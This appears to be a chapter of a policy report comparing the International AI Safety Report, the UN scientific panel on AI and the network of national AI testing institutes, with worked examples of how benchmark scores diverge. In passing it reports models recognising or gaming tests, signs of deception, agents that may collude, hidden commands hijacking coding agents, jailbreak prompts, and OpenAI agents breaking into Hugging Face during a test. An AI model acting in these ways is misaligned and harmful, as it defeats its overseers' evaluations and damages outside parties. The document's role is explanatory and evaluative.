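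Governments choose their own nominees to the panel, and not all of them are scientists. The July 2025 panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes professors from Brazil, Chile and China, but also France's national coordinator for AI, a Sony executive for Japan and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. The UK government says there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition. Officials and companies both commented on drafts, so this can only mean that neither had a veto.

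### Speed and candour, but little ownership

Unlike the climate panel's key documents, the report does not need line-by-line approval from governments, which saves a great deal of time. DSIT expected Mila's contract to start on 3 June 2025, and the 2026 edition came out eight months later, on 3 February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. Including planning, which began in February 2025, the cycle took about a year. The rules called for the full first edition in the last quarter of 2024, but it appeared slightly late, on 29 January 2025.

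The design also protects findings that governments dislike, because the chair has the final say over the text. A government can argue against a paragraph and ask for a footnote, but it cannot remove the paragraph. This rule constrains the British government as much as foreign ones, although Britain has more potential leverage than any other state because its ministers appoint the chair and it pays the writers. The Report is also Crown copyright, but an open licence lets anyone reuse it.

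The drawback is that no government is committed to the Report's findings. In a disclaimer to the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the Report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and that the panel "provided technical feedback only". A minister can therefore praise the Report in a foreword and then ignore it without contradicting anything the government has approved. A government can also leave the panel without breaking any commitment.

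The report also depends heavily on its chair, Yoshua Bengio, who has public views on what governments should do and signed the scientists' letter of October 2026. He tries to keep his own views separate from his role as chair. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he made clear that he was speaking as a researcher when he said that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. But for people who distrust his politics, the only safeguards against his influence are the writers, the reviewers and the right to a footnote.

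### Two editions and the updates between them

The report first appeared as an interim version in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The full 2025 edition followed before the Paris summit, with summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. It covered copyright, privacy and environmental impact as well as biological attacks and the manipulation of public opinion (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*).

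By autumn, the Report was out of date in several places. In its first Key Update, published in October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that AI was changing too quickly for a single yearly publication, sometimes significantly within weeks. They focused on new capabilities and their implications for biological risk, cybersecurity and human oversight. A second Key Update followed in November.

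The 2026 edition runs to 220 pages and has a narrower scope. After consultation, the writers limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. They did this partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new UN Panel. They also added forecasts and scenarios, drawing on research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

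### What the 2026 edition found about evidence and testing

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. In the relatively mild case of fraud, researchers have documented many scams that use AI-generated content, but they have little systematic data on how common or severe these scams are.

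Biological weapons are a harder case. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The companies had to choose these safeguards before anyone had settled whether the models would provide that help, so the safeguards are not evidence that the models would have done so.

The 2026 edition also reports that models now recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

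Benchmarks can also make models look more capable than they are. The October update reports that the best models solved about 40% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in late 2024 and more than 60% by the following summer. But one analysis found that up to 35% of the text in models' answers matched the benchmark word for word, compared with 18% on similar coding tasks, which suggests that the models had seen the problems in training. On another benchmark, designed to prevent this, the top model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools.

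These doubts turned out to be justified. Twenty days after the 2026 edition appeared, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI.

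The Report's figures on autonomy went out of date even faster. The October update cited a measure of the longest task, judged by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. The best result had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks. METR had revised its set of tasks since the earlier result, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that revision could hardly explain an eightfold difference.

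The biggest change since publication concerns loss of control. In October 2025, the evidence that models could mislead their evaluators came mainly from laboratory studies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. When the UN Panel reported on the incident in September, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in "a real system, not a laboratory", according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The 2026 edition's summary of key developments had warned that tests might fail to detect a danger, but in July the test itself harmed an outside company.

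### The United States leaves and China stays

The 2025 edition came out nine days after President Trump took office, so the American support for it dated from the Biden administration. The US nominee, a Commerce Department lawyer, was still on the panel list in July 2025, and the October update gave the number of countries as 30. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), on Bengio's website, gives the number for the new edition as 29. The US is the only country on the July list that is no longer included.

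Bengio confirmed the American decision in an interview when the 2026 edition came out. He said the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but had declined to sign the final one. Governments do not approve the text, so the United States presumably refused to be listed as a backer.

The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so the reason can only be inferred. About two weeks later, the head of the American delegation in New Delhi recalled that Vice President Vance had tried to move the discussion of AI "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In June, a senior State Department official said that the administration opposed working with international governing bodies on frameworks for AI but saw potential benefits in cooperation on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes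 global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Neither official was explaining the decision about the Report.

The US administration may have withheld its backing because it objected to the Report's emphasis on risk, or because it saw no advantage in backing a project it had inherited. A general dislike of international texts does not explain the lack of US backing well, because the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration that same month. The Report's scope should also have suited Washington better than before, since it no longer included bias and the environment.

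The United States no longer has an official nominee on the Report's panel, but the Report lost little American expertise. The 2026 edition has writers from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. However, panel members also commit to sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries, and no official nominee now does this with the US government, which has more influence over frontier developers than any other government.

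China remained one of the nominating countries. Its nominee in July 2025 was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two scientists from Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Their participation is useful because Chinese scientists can object to a draft while the writers can still change it. Participation does not amount to formal agreement with the findings, whether by China, Britain or India.

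### Does the Report overweight extreme risks?

Some scientists think this line of work takes far-fetched dangers too seriously. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed warnings of an existential threat as nonsense. The Report's new scope makes it more vulnerable to this criticism, because it still covers loss of control but no longer covers bias and loss of privacy, which affect people today.

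Bengio answers that the evidence has changed. He told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that signs of deception and cheating in frontier models now made it impossible to deny the risks entirely. He also thinks people pay too little attention to the more political danger that companies or politicians will use AI to entrench their own power.

Judging by its table of contents, the 2026 edition spends about 50 pages describing risks. Loss of control takes up about eight of them, more than any other subject, and biological and chemical risks take up seven. The remaining 35 or so cover cyberattacks, fraud, manipulation, unreliable systems, jobs and human autonomy. Two Princeton computer scientists who are prominent sceptics of extreme risk also contributed, Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor as a writer.

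On this count the Report is not mainly about catastrophe, although critics can fairly reply that the UN Panel has not yet shown that it will cover the subjects the Report dropped. The July break-in strengthens Bengio's case on loss of control but has no bearing on biological weapons, where the evidence is still largely that tests cannot rule out the risk.

### A small budget and a temporary mandate

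Britain pays very little for the Report. Its contract with Mila for the interim version and the 2025 edition was worth £200,000, according to DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The contract for the 2026 edition was worth £720,000, and Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, lists another £62,820 for translation. The three sums total just under £1 million. The two-day summit at Bletchley cost DSIT £27.7 million, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request. The contracts exclude the salaries of AISI staff and the time of reviewers and panel members, so the Report's true cost is higher. Even so, other governments could easily afford to spend many times what Britain has spent on the contracts.

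A low budget is workable because the writers synthesise what others have published and do not test models themselves. They have no right of access to any company's systems. The rules let them cite high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, but they still depend partly on what developers choose to disclose, so the Report will not include a worrying test result that a company keeps to itself. The 2026 edition's evidence that state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks, for instance, comes from security analyses by AI companies.

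Governments have mostly used the Report by circulating it. In January 2025 the British science secretary, Peter Kyle, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that he would place the first edition in the libraries of both Houses. *International AI safety report 2026*, on the Australian government's website, summarises the second edition, for which British and Indian ministers wrote forewords. These steps help the findings reach officials, but they do not change any law, budget or standard. Bengio told Transformer that slow progress in managing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

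The mandate is the least secure part of the arrangement. In 2025 the British government extended Bengio's appointment by 12 months to deliver the 2026 edition, and Mila's contract for it ran only to 31 March 2026. Under that arrangement, the government must make a new decision for each edition. The summits at which Bengio presents the Report offer little more certainty. Their hosts are known through 2028, but *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a briefing Bengio co-authored, found that the series still relies on informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. Mila describes the UN Panel that Bengio co-chairs as a "standing mechanism", a permanence that Britain has been unable to give the Report on its own.

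## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts who review research on AI for the 193 member states of the United Nations. The General Assembly created the panel by resolution and appointed its members for three years, so its mandate is more secure than the one Britain gives the Report. The United States voted against the appointments. The experts study AI's benefits as well as its risks, and they published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

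### The resolution, the vote and the donors

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023. About a year later its members recommended a scientific panel and a separate policy forum. Governments accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) traces this history and cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. Guterres wanted the Panel to let such countries join the discussion as equals, whatever their technical capacity.

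The Assembly established the Panel and a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The Panel synthesises existing research, so it does not test models and has no right of access to them. Each year it must present a summary report to the Dialogue that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any. The Panel's co-chairs also brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI.

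More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places. Guterres recommended a list, and the Assembly voted on it in February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States requested a recorded vote and objected strongly to the Panel's creation. According to the United Nations meeting record, the result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote, so about three-fifths of the membership voted for the list.

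The American vote was consistent with the administration's wider opposition to global governance of AI, but two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are on the Panel. China, which voted for the Panel, also has two members, as does Germany. No other country has more than one. Iran, Israel and Russia each have a member. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029 and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The American and Chinese members can therefore contribute expertise, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

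The members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and answer to the Panel on content. Nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN, such as its education and telecommunications agencies.

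The Panel's funding is less secure than its mandate. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them, but does not give the amounts. Having four donors is better than depending on one government, as the Report does, but all four give voluntarily, and neither the United States nor China is among them. The analysts at Fudan University point out that developed countries and a few foundations still pay for many mechanisms that serve poorer countries, and they want donors to share ownership as well as supply agendas.

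Funding from the UN's regular budget might not be much safer. When Guterres presented the Panel's report, he complained that member states do not always pay their contributions in full or on time. The UN also had to credit states with "unspent" money it had never received, until the General Assembly changed that rule on a trial basis the day before he spoke, according to the UN transcript of the briefing.

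### A first report in six weeks

The Panel first met in March 2026. Its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half. They organised their findings into seven domains:

- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, technical systems and the environment
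- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Panel attributes much of the problem to developers holding the information. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and they set the thresholds at which they would restrict a release. Some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mainly see the test data that companies choose to share. In medicine and aviation, by contrast, independent assessors examine products against common standards.

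Better access would not solve everything, because the tests themselves have weaknesses. Besides the problems that Bengio's Report described, such as memorised answers and models that recognise a test, the Panel points out that the best models now score almost full marks on a growing number of benchmarks. Testers can then no longer tell a very capable model from a still better one. The Panel describes three partial remedies:

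- Testers can give models practical tasks in a working environment, which costs more to build than a quiz.
- Researchers can train a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. For a closed model, outsiders need much deeper access to do this.
- Developers and regulators can monitor models after release. There is no common way to do this while protecting users' privacy, and developers cannot see how people use models they have downloaded.

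The Panel's main addition to the earlier literature is its coverage of languages and places that safety researchers often neglect. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation changed "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A test in English would miss that error. Safeguards designed around American bank fraud may also fail to detect East African scams that use mobile-money services.

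The Panel concludes that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In one set of experiments, attackers hid commands in documents or code that widely used coding agents would read, and up to 84% of the attempts succeeded. The Panel also warns that agents may collude and that testers cannot detect such risks by examining one agent at a time. Ten days after the report came out, OpenAI's agents began their joint attack on Hugging Face. The Panel had correctly identified a weakness in how developers were testing agents, although it had not predicted the attack.

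Much of the Panel's evidence comes from other assessments and from companies. The Panel cites the 2026 edition of Bengio's Report for several of its main points, including the dependence on developers' goodwill and the dilemma of acting before the evidence is clear. It also describes how a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For this and related examples, it relies largely on material from Anthropic, which made the model, and from Mozilla, which used it to find bugs in the Firefox browser. The Panel had little choice without its own access, but this reliance exposes it to the selective disclosure it criticises.

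### What the Panel could not assess

The Panel acknowledges gaps in its evidence. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise someone needs to develop a biological weapon, but the Panel cannot tell how large the risk is or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. It cannot say whether time saved on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, or what will happen to jobs. It also cannot trace how millions of private conversations with chatbots affect a society as a whole.

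AI's environmental effects are hard to compare because no standard measurements cover the whole process from mining the materials to scrapping the hardware. The Panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but little evidence about which ones work. This lack of evidence matters most to a government that already accepts the risks and wants to know what to do.

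The resolution excludes military AI for political reasons, so the report also leaves out autonomous weapons. The Panel treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain. It can study how a chatbot might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not how a state might use AI in a weapons programme. The exclusion probably made the Panel easier for military powers to accept, but it means the Panel does not address some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

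The panel's report covers most of the topics that Bengio's Report dropped in 2026. Privacy and bias appear in several chapters, and the environment gets a short passage and may get its own brief later. The report barely mentions copyright. Its wide scope leaves little room for detail. The chapter on security, technical systems and the environment takes up three of the 18 pages of findings by domain, and most of that is a single case study on hacking.

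### Describing without prescribing

At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the Panel had not called for an international body to examine models before release. The question was topical because the United States had just restored access to two Anthropic models that it had withdrawn. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role and would politicise its work. Ressa argued that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

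The argument is reasonable, but the Panel does not follow it consistently. The Panel writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It says the most urgent change in governance is to move from moderating content to regulating how systems are designed. It also calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks among developers, governments and scientists, though as a UN body it is not a neutral judge of that. Many readers will agree with all three statements, but a government that thinks the UN is overreaching can quote them as evidence, and the Panel had little to gain from including them in a scientific assessment.

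### Geneva and Barbados

Governments had five days to read the report before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, and Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador, co-chaired it. On the eve of the meeting, Tammsaar said that other countries had many questions because frontier developers were concentrated in just two, and that developing countries feared they might never catch up (Kawamori, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). In the same set of interviews, Ressa asked whether UN member states would now act.

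Guterres told the opening session that AI was spreading faster than anyone, including its developers, could keep up with (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*). He set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also wanted countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, so that safeguards would spread with the technology (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*).

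These were the Secretary-General's priorities, and governments did not turn them into commitments in Geneva. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that participants emphasised collaboration based on science, but it mentions no decision. Ressa had said at the launch that the "prescribing" would happen in Geneva, but the Panel presented its findings there and governments discussed them. That is a modest use of a scientific report, although two days would have been very little time for so many states to agree on anything more.

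The Panel published again within a year, reporting in September on the attack on Hugging Face, about two months after it happened. The resolution lets the Panel issue such thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary.

In November the Panel met in Barbados, where Guterres called for a risk-management framework within a year. The Panel cannot write such a framework without abandoning its rule against prescription, but it could help by studying which existing safeguards work, a question on which it found little evidence in July. Governments would have to negotiate the rest, and the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is the obvious place to start. The deadline falls in the same month as the G20 summit in Manchester, where Burnham wants leaders to approve their own agreement. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the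 framework.

### The comparison with the climate panel

Governments have much more control over the IPCC's conclusions than over the UN Panel's. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the IPCC's procedure. Appointed scientists divide into working groups and write long reports based on peer-reviewed research. Representatives of 195 governments then approve each summary for policymakers line by line. The whole cycle typically takes five to seven years.

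| | IPCC | The Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | Every five to seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
| **Who settles the text** | Scientists write it, and governments approve the summary | The chair, after comments from governments' nominees and others | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| **Evidence** | Peer-reviewed research | Published work, some of it not peer-reviewed | Published work, including preprints and company reports |
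| **Subject** | Climate change | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of non-military AI |

Government approval gives the findings authority. A government that has accepted a sentence about rising temperatures cannot easily dismiss it at the next negotiation, and its officials can put the finding directly into policy. Pouget and colleagues also see value in the negotiation itself, because the officials involved go on to work together in other international forums. Governments did not approve the UN Panel's report in this way, and it commits them no more than Bengio's Report does.

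Maintaining this authority makes the IPCC more cautious as well as slower. Critics have accused it of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Pouget and colleagues think political interests are most likely to dilute findings where uncertainty is greatest, for example when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. Much of what governments want to know about advanced AI is similarly uncertain, including how likely people are to lose control of it.

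Removing government approval makes an assessment faster and protects it from diplomatic pressure, but a large panel will still tend towards moderate conclusions. Ressa described the Panel's findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on them, and the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation.

The stronger argument against copying the IPCC is that its process is too slow for AI. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At the slower rate, tasks would become roughly three times longer in one year and 380 times longer over a five-year cycle. At the faster rate, they would become roughly eight times longer in one year. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, but a summary that took five years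 to approve would describe systems that developers had long since replaced.

Some evidence changed even in the six weeks the Panel spent writing. The Panel's figures, which run to May, show the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rising from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On 12 June Epoch AI published a corrected version of the test, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction does not mean that progress was an illusion, but negotiating a number that might need revising within weeks would be a poor use of diplomats' time.

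Some features of the older panels would still suit AI. Pouget and colleagues describe the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) as a more flexible model. Its member governments help set the objectives and outline of each assessment before the scientists begin. They also approve the summaries, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. Working groups form and dissolve as needed. For AI, governments could choose the questions in advance without controlling the answers. This would give them some stake in the result and add little delay to the writing.

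Governments could also approve the parts of an assessment that change slowly, such as the definition of a serious incident or the information a developer should publish about a test. These might remain useful for several years. Model scores go out of date sooner, so the scientists could update them without government approval. But the most alarming findings are often the newest, and no government would have approved them. States would still have the approved parts to build on when a new model arrives.

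More immediately, full approval would require all member states to accept each line, so a US administration that opposes the Panel could delay or weaken the text. If the others went ahead without the United States, the text would lack the approval of the country where most leading AI developers are based. The Panel's present design at least prevents any government from blocking its findings.

### Can one body do the whole job?

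The 24 authors of the paper by Pouget and colleagues had considered these trade-offs before the UN Panel existed. Their paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. They argued that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because the requirements conflict:

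- A broad membership wins political support but makes the work slower.
- A wide range of subjects appeals to more countries but makes the result less coherent. A narrow one may look as if rich countries are imposing their own worries. The Irish member of the Report's advisory panel, for example, objected that the tone of the interim version was too negative.
- Peer review makes the evidence more rigorous, but it excludes the newest information, much of which companies keep to themselves.

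They therefore proposed two assessments. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrow annual one on the risks of advanced AI. The two groups could share advisers and attend each other's meetings, but too close a connection might slow the scientists down or make the UN process less inclusive.

Part of the argument for having two assessments has held up well. Bengio's Report now covers only emerging risks, and the Panel covers AI more broadly. The Panel could also write quickly because it could draw on the Report's recent review of the technical evidence. In only six weeks, its members could not have reviewed emerging risks in the same depth and also written about farming and schools.

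However, Pouget and colleagues had recommended that governments write the UN assessment together with scientists. They warned that a purely scientific process at the UN could dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every state. The General Assembly chose something close to that purely scientific process. Both existing assessments are annual, rely on independent experts, and do not need governments' approval. They divide the subject matter between them, but nobody is doing the slower political work of getting states to accept a common set of facts.

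The first half of the warning has partly come true, since the Panel treats security only briefly. The second half is harder to judge after one report. The Panel has gained some legitimacy from the Assembly's vote and from having members from 37 countries, compared with 29 in the Report's latest list. But the United States backs neither body, so having two of them has not solved the most serious membership problem.

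The Panel and the Report are also closely connected, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. This makes it easier to avoid duplication. It also gives a government that distrusts him a reason to discount both, and a finding that appears in both may not have been confirmed independently, since the Panel often cites the Report. A different chair for one of them would reduce this risk with little downside.

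No one has also settled who should host the narrower assessment. Pouget and colleagues suggested three hosts, each with a drawback. The network of national institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, had weaker funding. They advised Britain to keep running the Report until another process was established, and more than two years later Britain still runs it.

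Folding the Report into the UN Panel would give the Report a longer mandate, but it might lose the speed and technical depth on which the Panel itself depends. Keeping them separate seems better for now, provided that governments become more involved in the Panel's work. They could begin without a new resolution, because the Panel has offered to take on tasks that member states set. Governments could put questions to it before its next annual report, due for the New York meeting in May 2027.

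## The network of national AI safety institutes and its joint tests

The international network of AI safety institutes (the Network) consists of government bodies, from nine countries and the European Union, that test advanced AI. Its members compare their methods and sometimes test the same model. Bengio's Report and the UN Panel depend on results that others publish, but the institutes can run models themselves. They published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and found that competent teams can get very different scores from the same model.

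### Founding and membership

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, TIME reported. It first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. All ten are still members.

They agreed on a mission statement that describes the Network as a forum for technical expertise. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, they also chose four priorities:

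- research on AI safety
- good practice in testing models
- common ways to interpret the results
- wider participation and information sharing

China is not a member of the Network, although it took part in the Bletchley summit, as Silicon UK pointed out when the United States announced the first meeting. Most members are American allies or close partners, which probably makes it easier for them to show one another how they test for dangerous abilities. But Chinese developers have no particular reason to accept a testing method that their own government's scientists did not help design. India is also outside the Network, even though members have tested models in Hindi and Telugu.

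### CAISI and the change of name

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new centre kept the job of testing models for risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Biden administration had already emphasised these risks, and when the Network was launched it also set up a taskforce, led by the institute, to test models for them with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. CAISI's duties beyond running tests changed more. It became the industry's main contact in government for testing and had to resist foreign regulation of American companies.

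American participation in joint tests also fell. The United States helped to lead the pilot in 2024 and contributed analysis to the exercise published in February 2025, but took no part in the one published that July. The timing suggests a link to the conversion but does not prove one. The July testers still used CAISI's software to run one set of hacking tasks.

The Network dropped "safety" from its name six months after the American institute did, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI announced the new name on 8 December 2025, after members had met in San Diego the week before, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change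 as a renewed focus on long-term priorities. In the United States, NIST's AI Safety Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in 2026 and took on innovation and adoption as goals, The National (2026) reported.

The joint tests had been about measurement from the start, so the new name made less difference to them than to the network's wider agenda, which became narrower. In 2024 the members had also issued a research agenda on AI-generated fakes and a joint statement on assessing risks, and their mission statement covered reducing risks as well as understanding them. The British announcement of the new name mentions only measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do.

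### Three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models tested** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in each of two strands |
| **Tasks** | Arithmetic, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages, and hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking |
| **Who ran the models** | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Singapore and the United Kingdom, with some repeat tests by Australia and Japan | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; the United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia for hacking |

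The pilot took place in October and November 2024. The three institutes chose public benchmarks that were already too easy for the best models, because they were more interested in comparing their methods than in the model. They used two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and their experts met every week.

### Why the same model got different scores

One of the benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples. Singapore's first result was 89.9%, Britain's was 94.8% and the United States' was 96.4%.

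The gap is too large to be due to chance. The standard GSM8K test has 1,319 problems. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of its score, the usual measure of random variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is about 0.5 percentage points for the American score, which matches the margin the Americans reported, and about 0.8 for Singapore's. The two scores differed by 6.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 1 point.

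The teams therefore exchanged code and read one another's records of the model's answers. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they found two causes. The first was the limit on how much text the model could write. If a model that reasons step by step reaches the limit before it gives its final answer, there is nothing to mark. The second was parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the text. If the right answer is 18 and the model writes, "She has 18 eggs left after baking 4 cakes," a program that takes the last number will record 4 and mark the answer wrong.

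After the teams fixed these issues, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, a gain of about 83 correct answers, although the model was no better at arithmetic. Britain's score was still 1.6 points below the American one. That gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance or to a remaining difference in method.

An error like this could matter a great deal in regulation. If a law had set a threshold of 95% on this test, the same model would have scored above it in the United States and below it in Britain and Singapore, and Singapore would then have changed its verdict after correcting its software. If the test had measured skill at building weapons, the faulty version would have made the model look safer than it was.

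The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, exposed a disagreement that debugging could not remove. The model has to answer questions about a passage, and some of the questions have no answer in it. The teams deliberately wrote their prompts differently.

| | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| **United Kingdom** | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
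| **United States** | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The score here is F1, or 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which combines precision (*P*, the share of the model's answer that is correct) with recall (*R*, the share of the correct answer that the model's answer includes). If the correct answer is "1889" and the model outputs "Paris in 1889", recall is 1 but precision is one third, so F1 is 0.5. An instruction to answer as briefly as possible can therefore raise the score even though the model itself is unchanged.

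None of these three scores is the true one. Britain's is closer to what a casual user would get, while the American score is a better guide to what a determined user could get out of the model. A ministry worried about misuse would usually want the American score, but it can't use such scores to compare two models if one institute worked hard on its prompts and another did not. The teams responded by reporting a range of results for different prompts. They also discussed pre-registration, in which testers write down their method before they begin.

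The US institute ran the general-knowledge test alone. The model did much better in English than in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had given it worked examples only in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers, and they made languages the subject of the next exercise.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

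For the exercise published in February 2025, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Most were requests for help with something harmful, such as a violent crime or a breach of privacy, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules ("jailbreaking"). Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages. A third model then classified each answer as acceptable or not, and people from the institutes checked the classifications in the languages they knew.

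In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model answered only about half of these acceptably. But English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best language.

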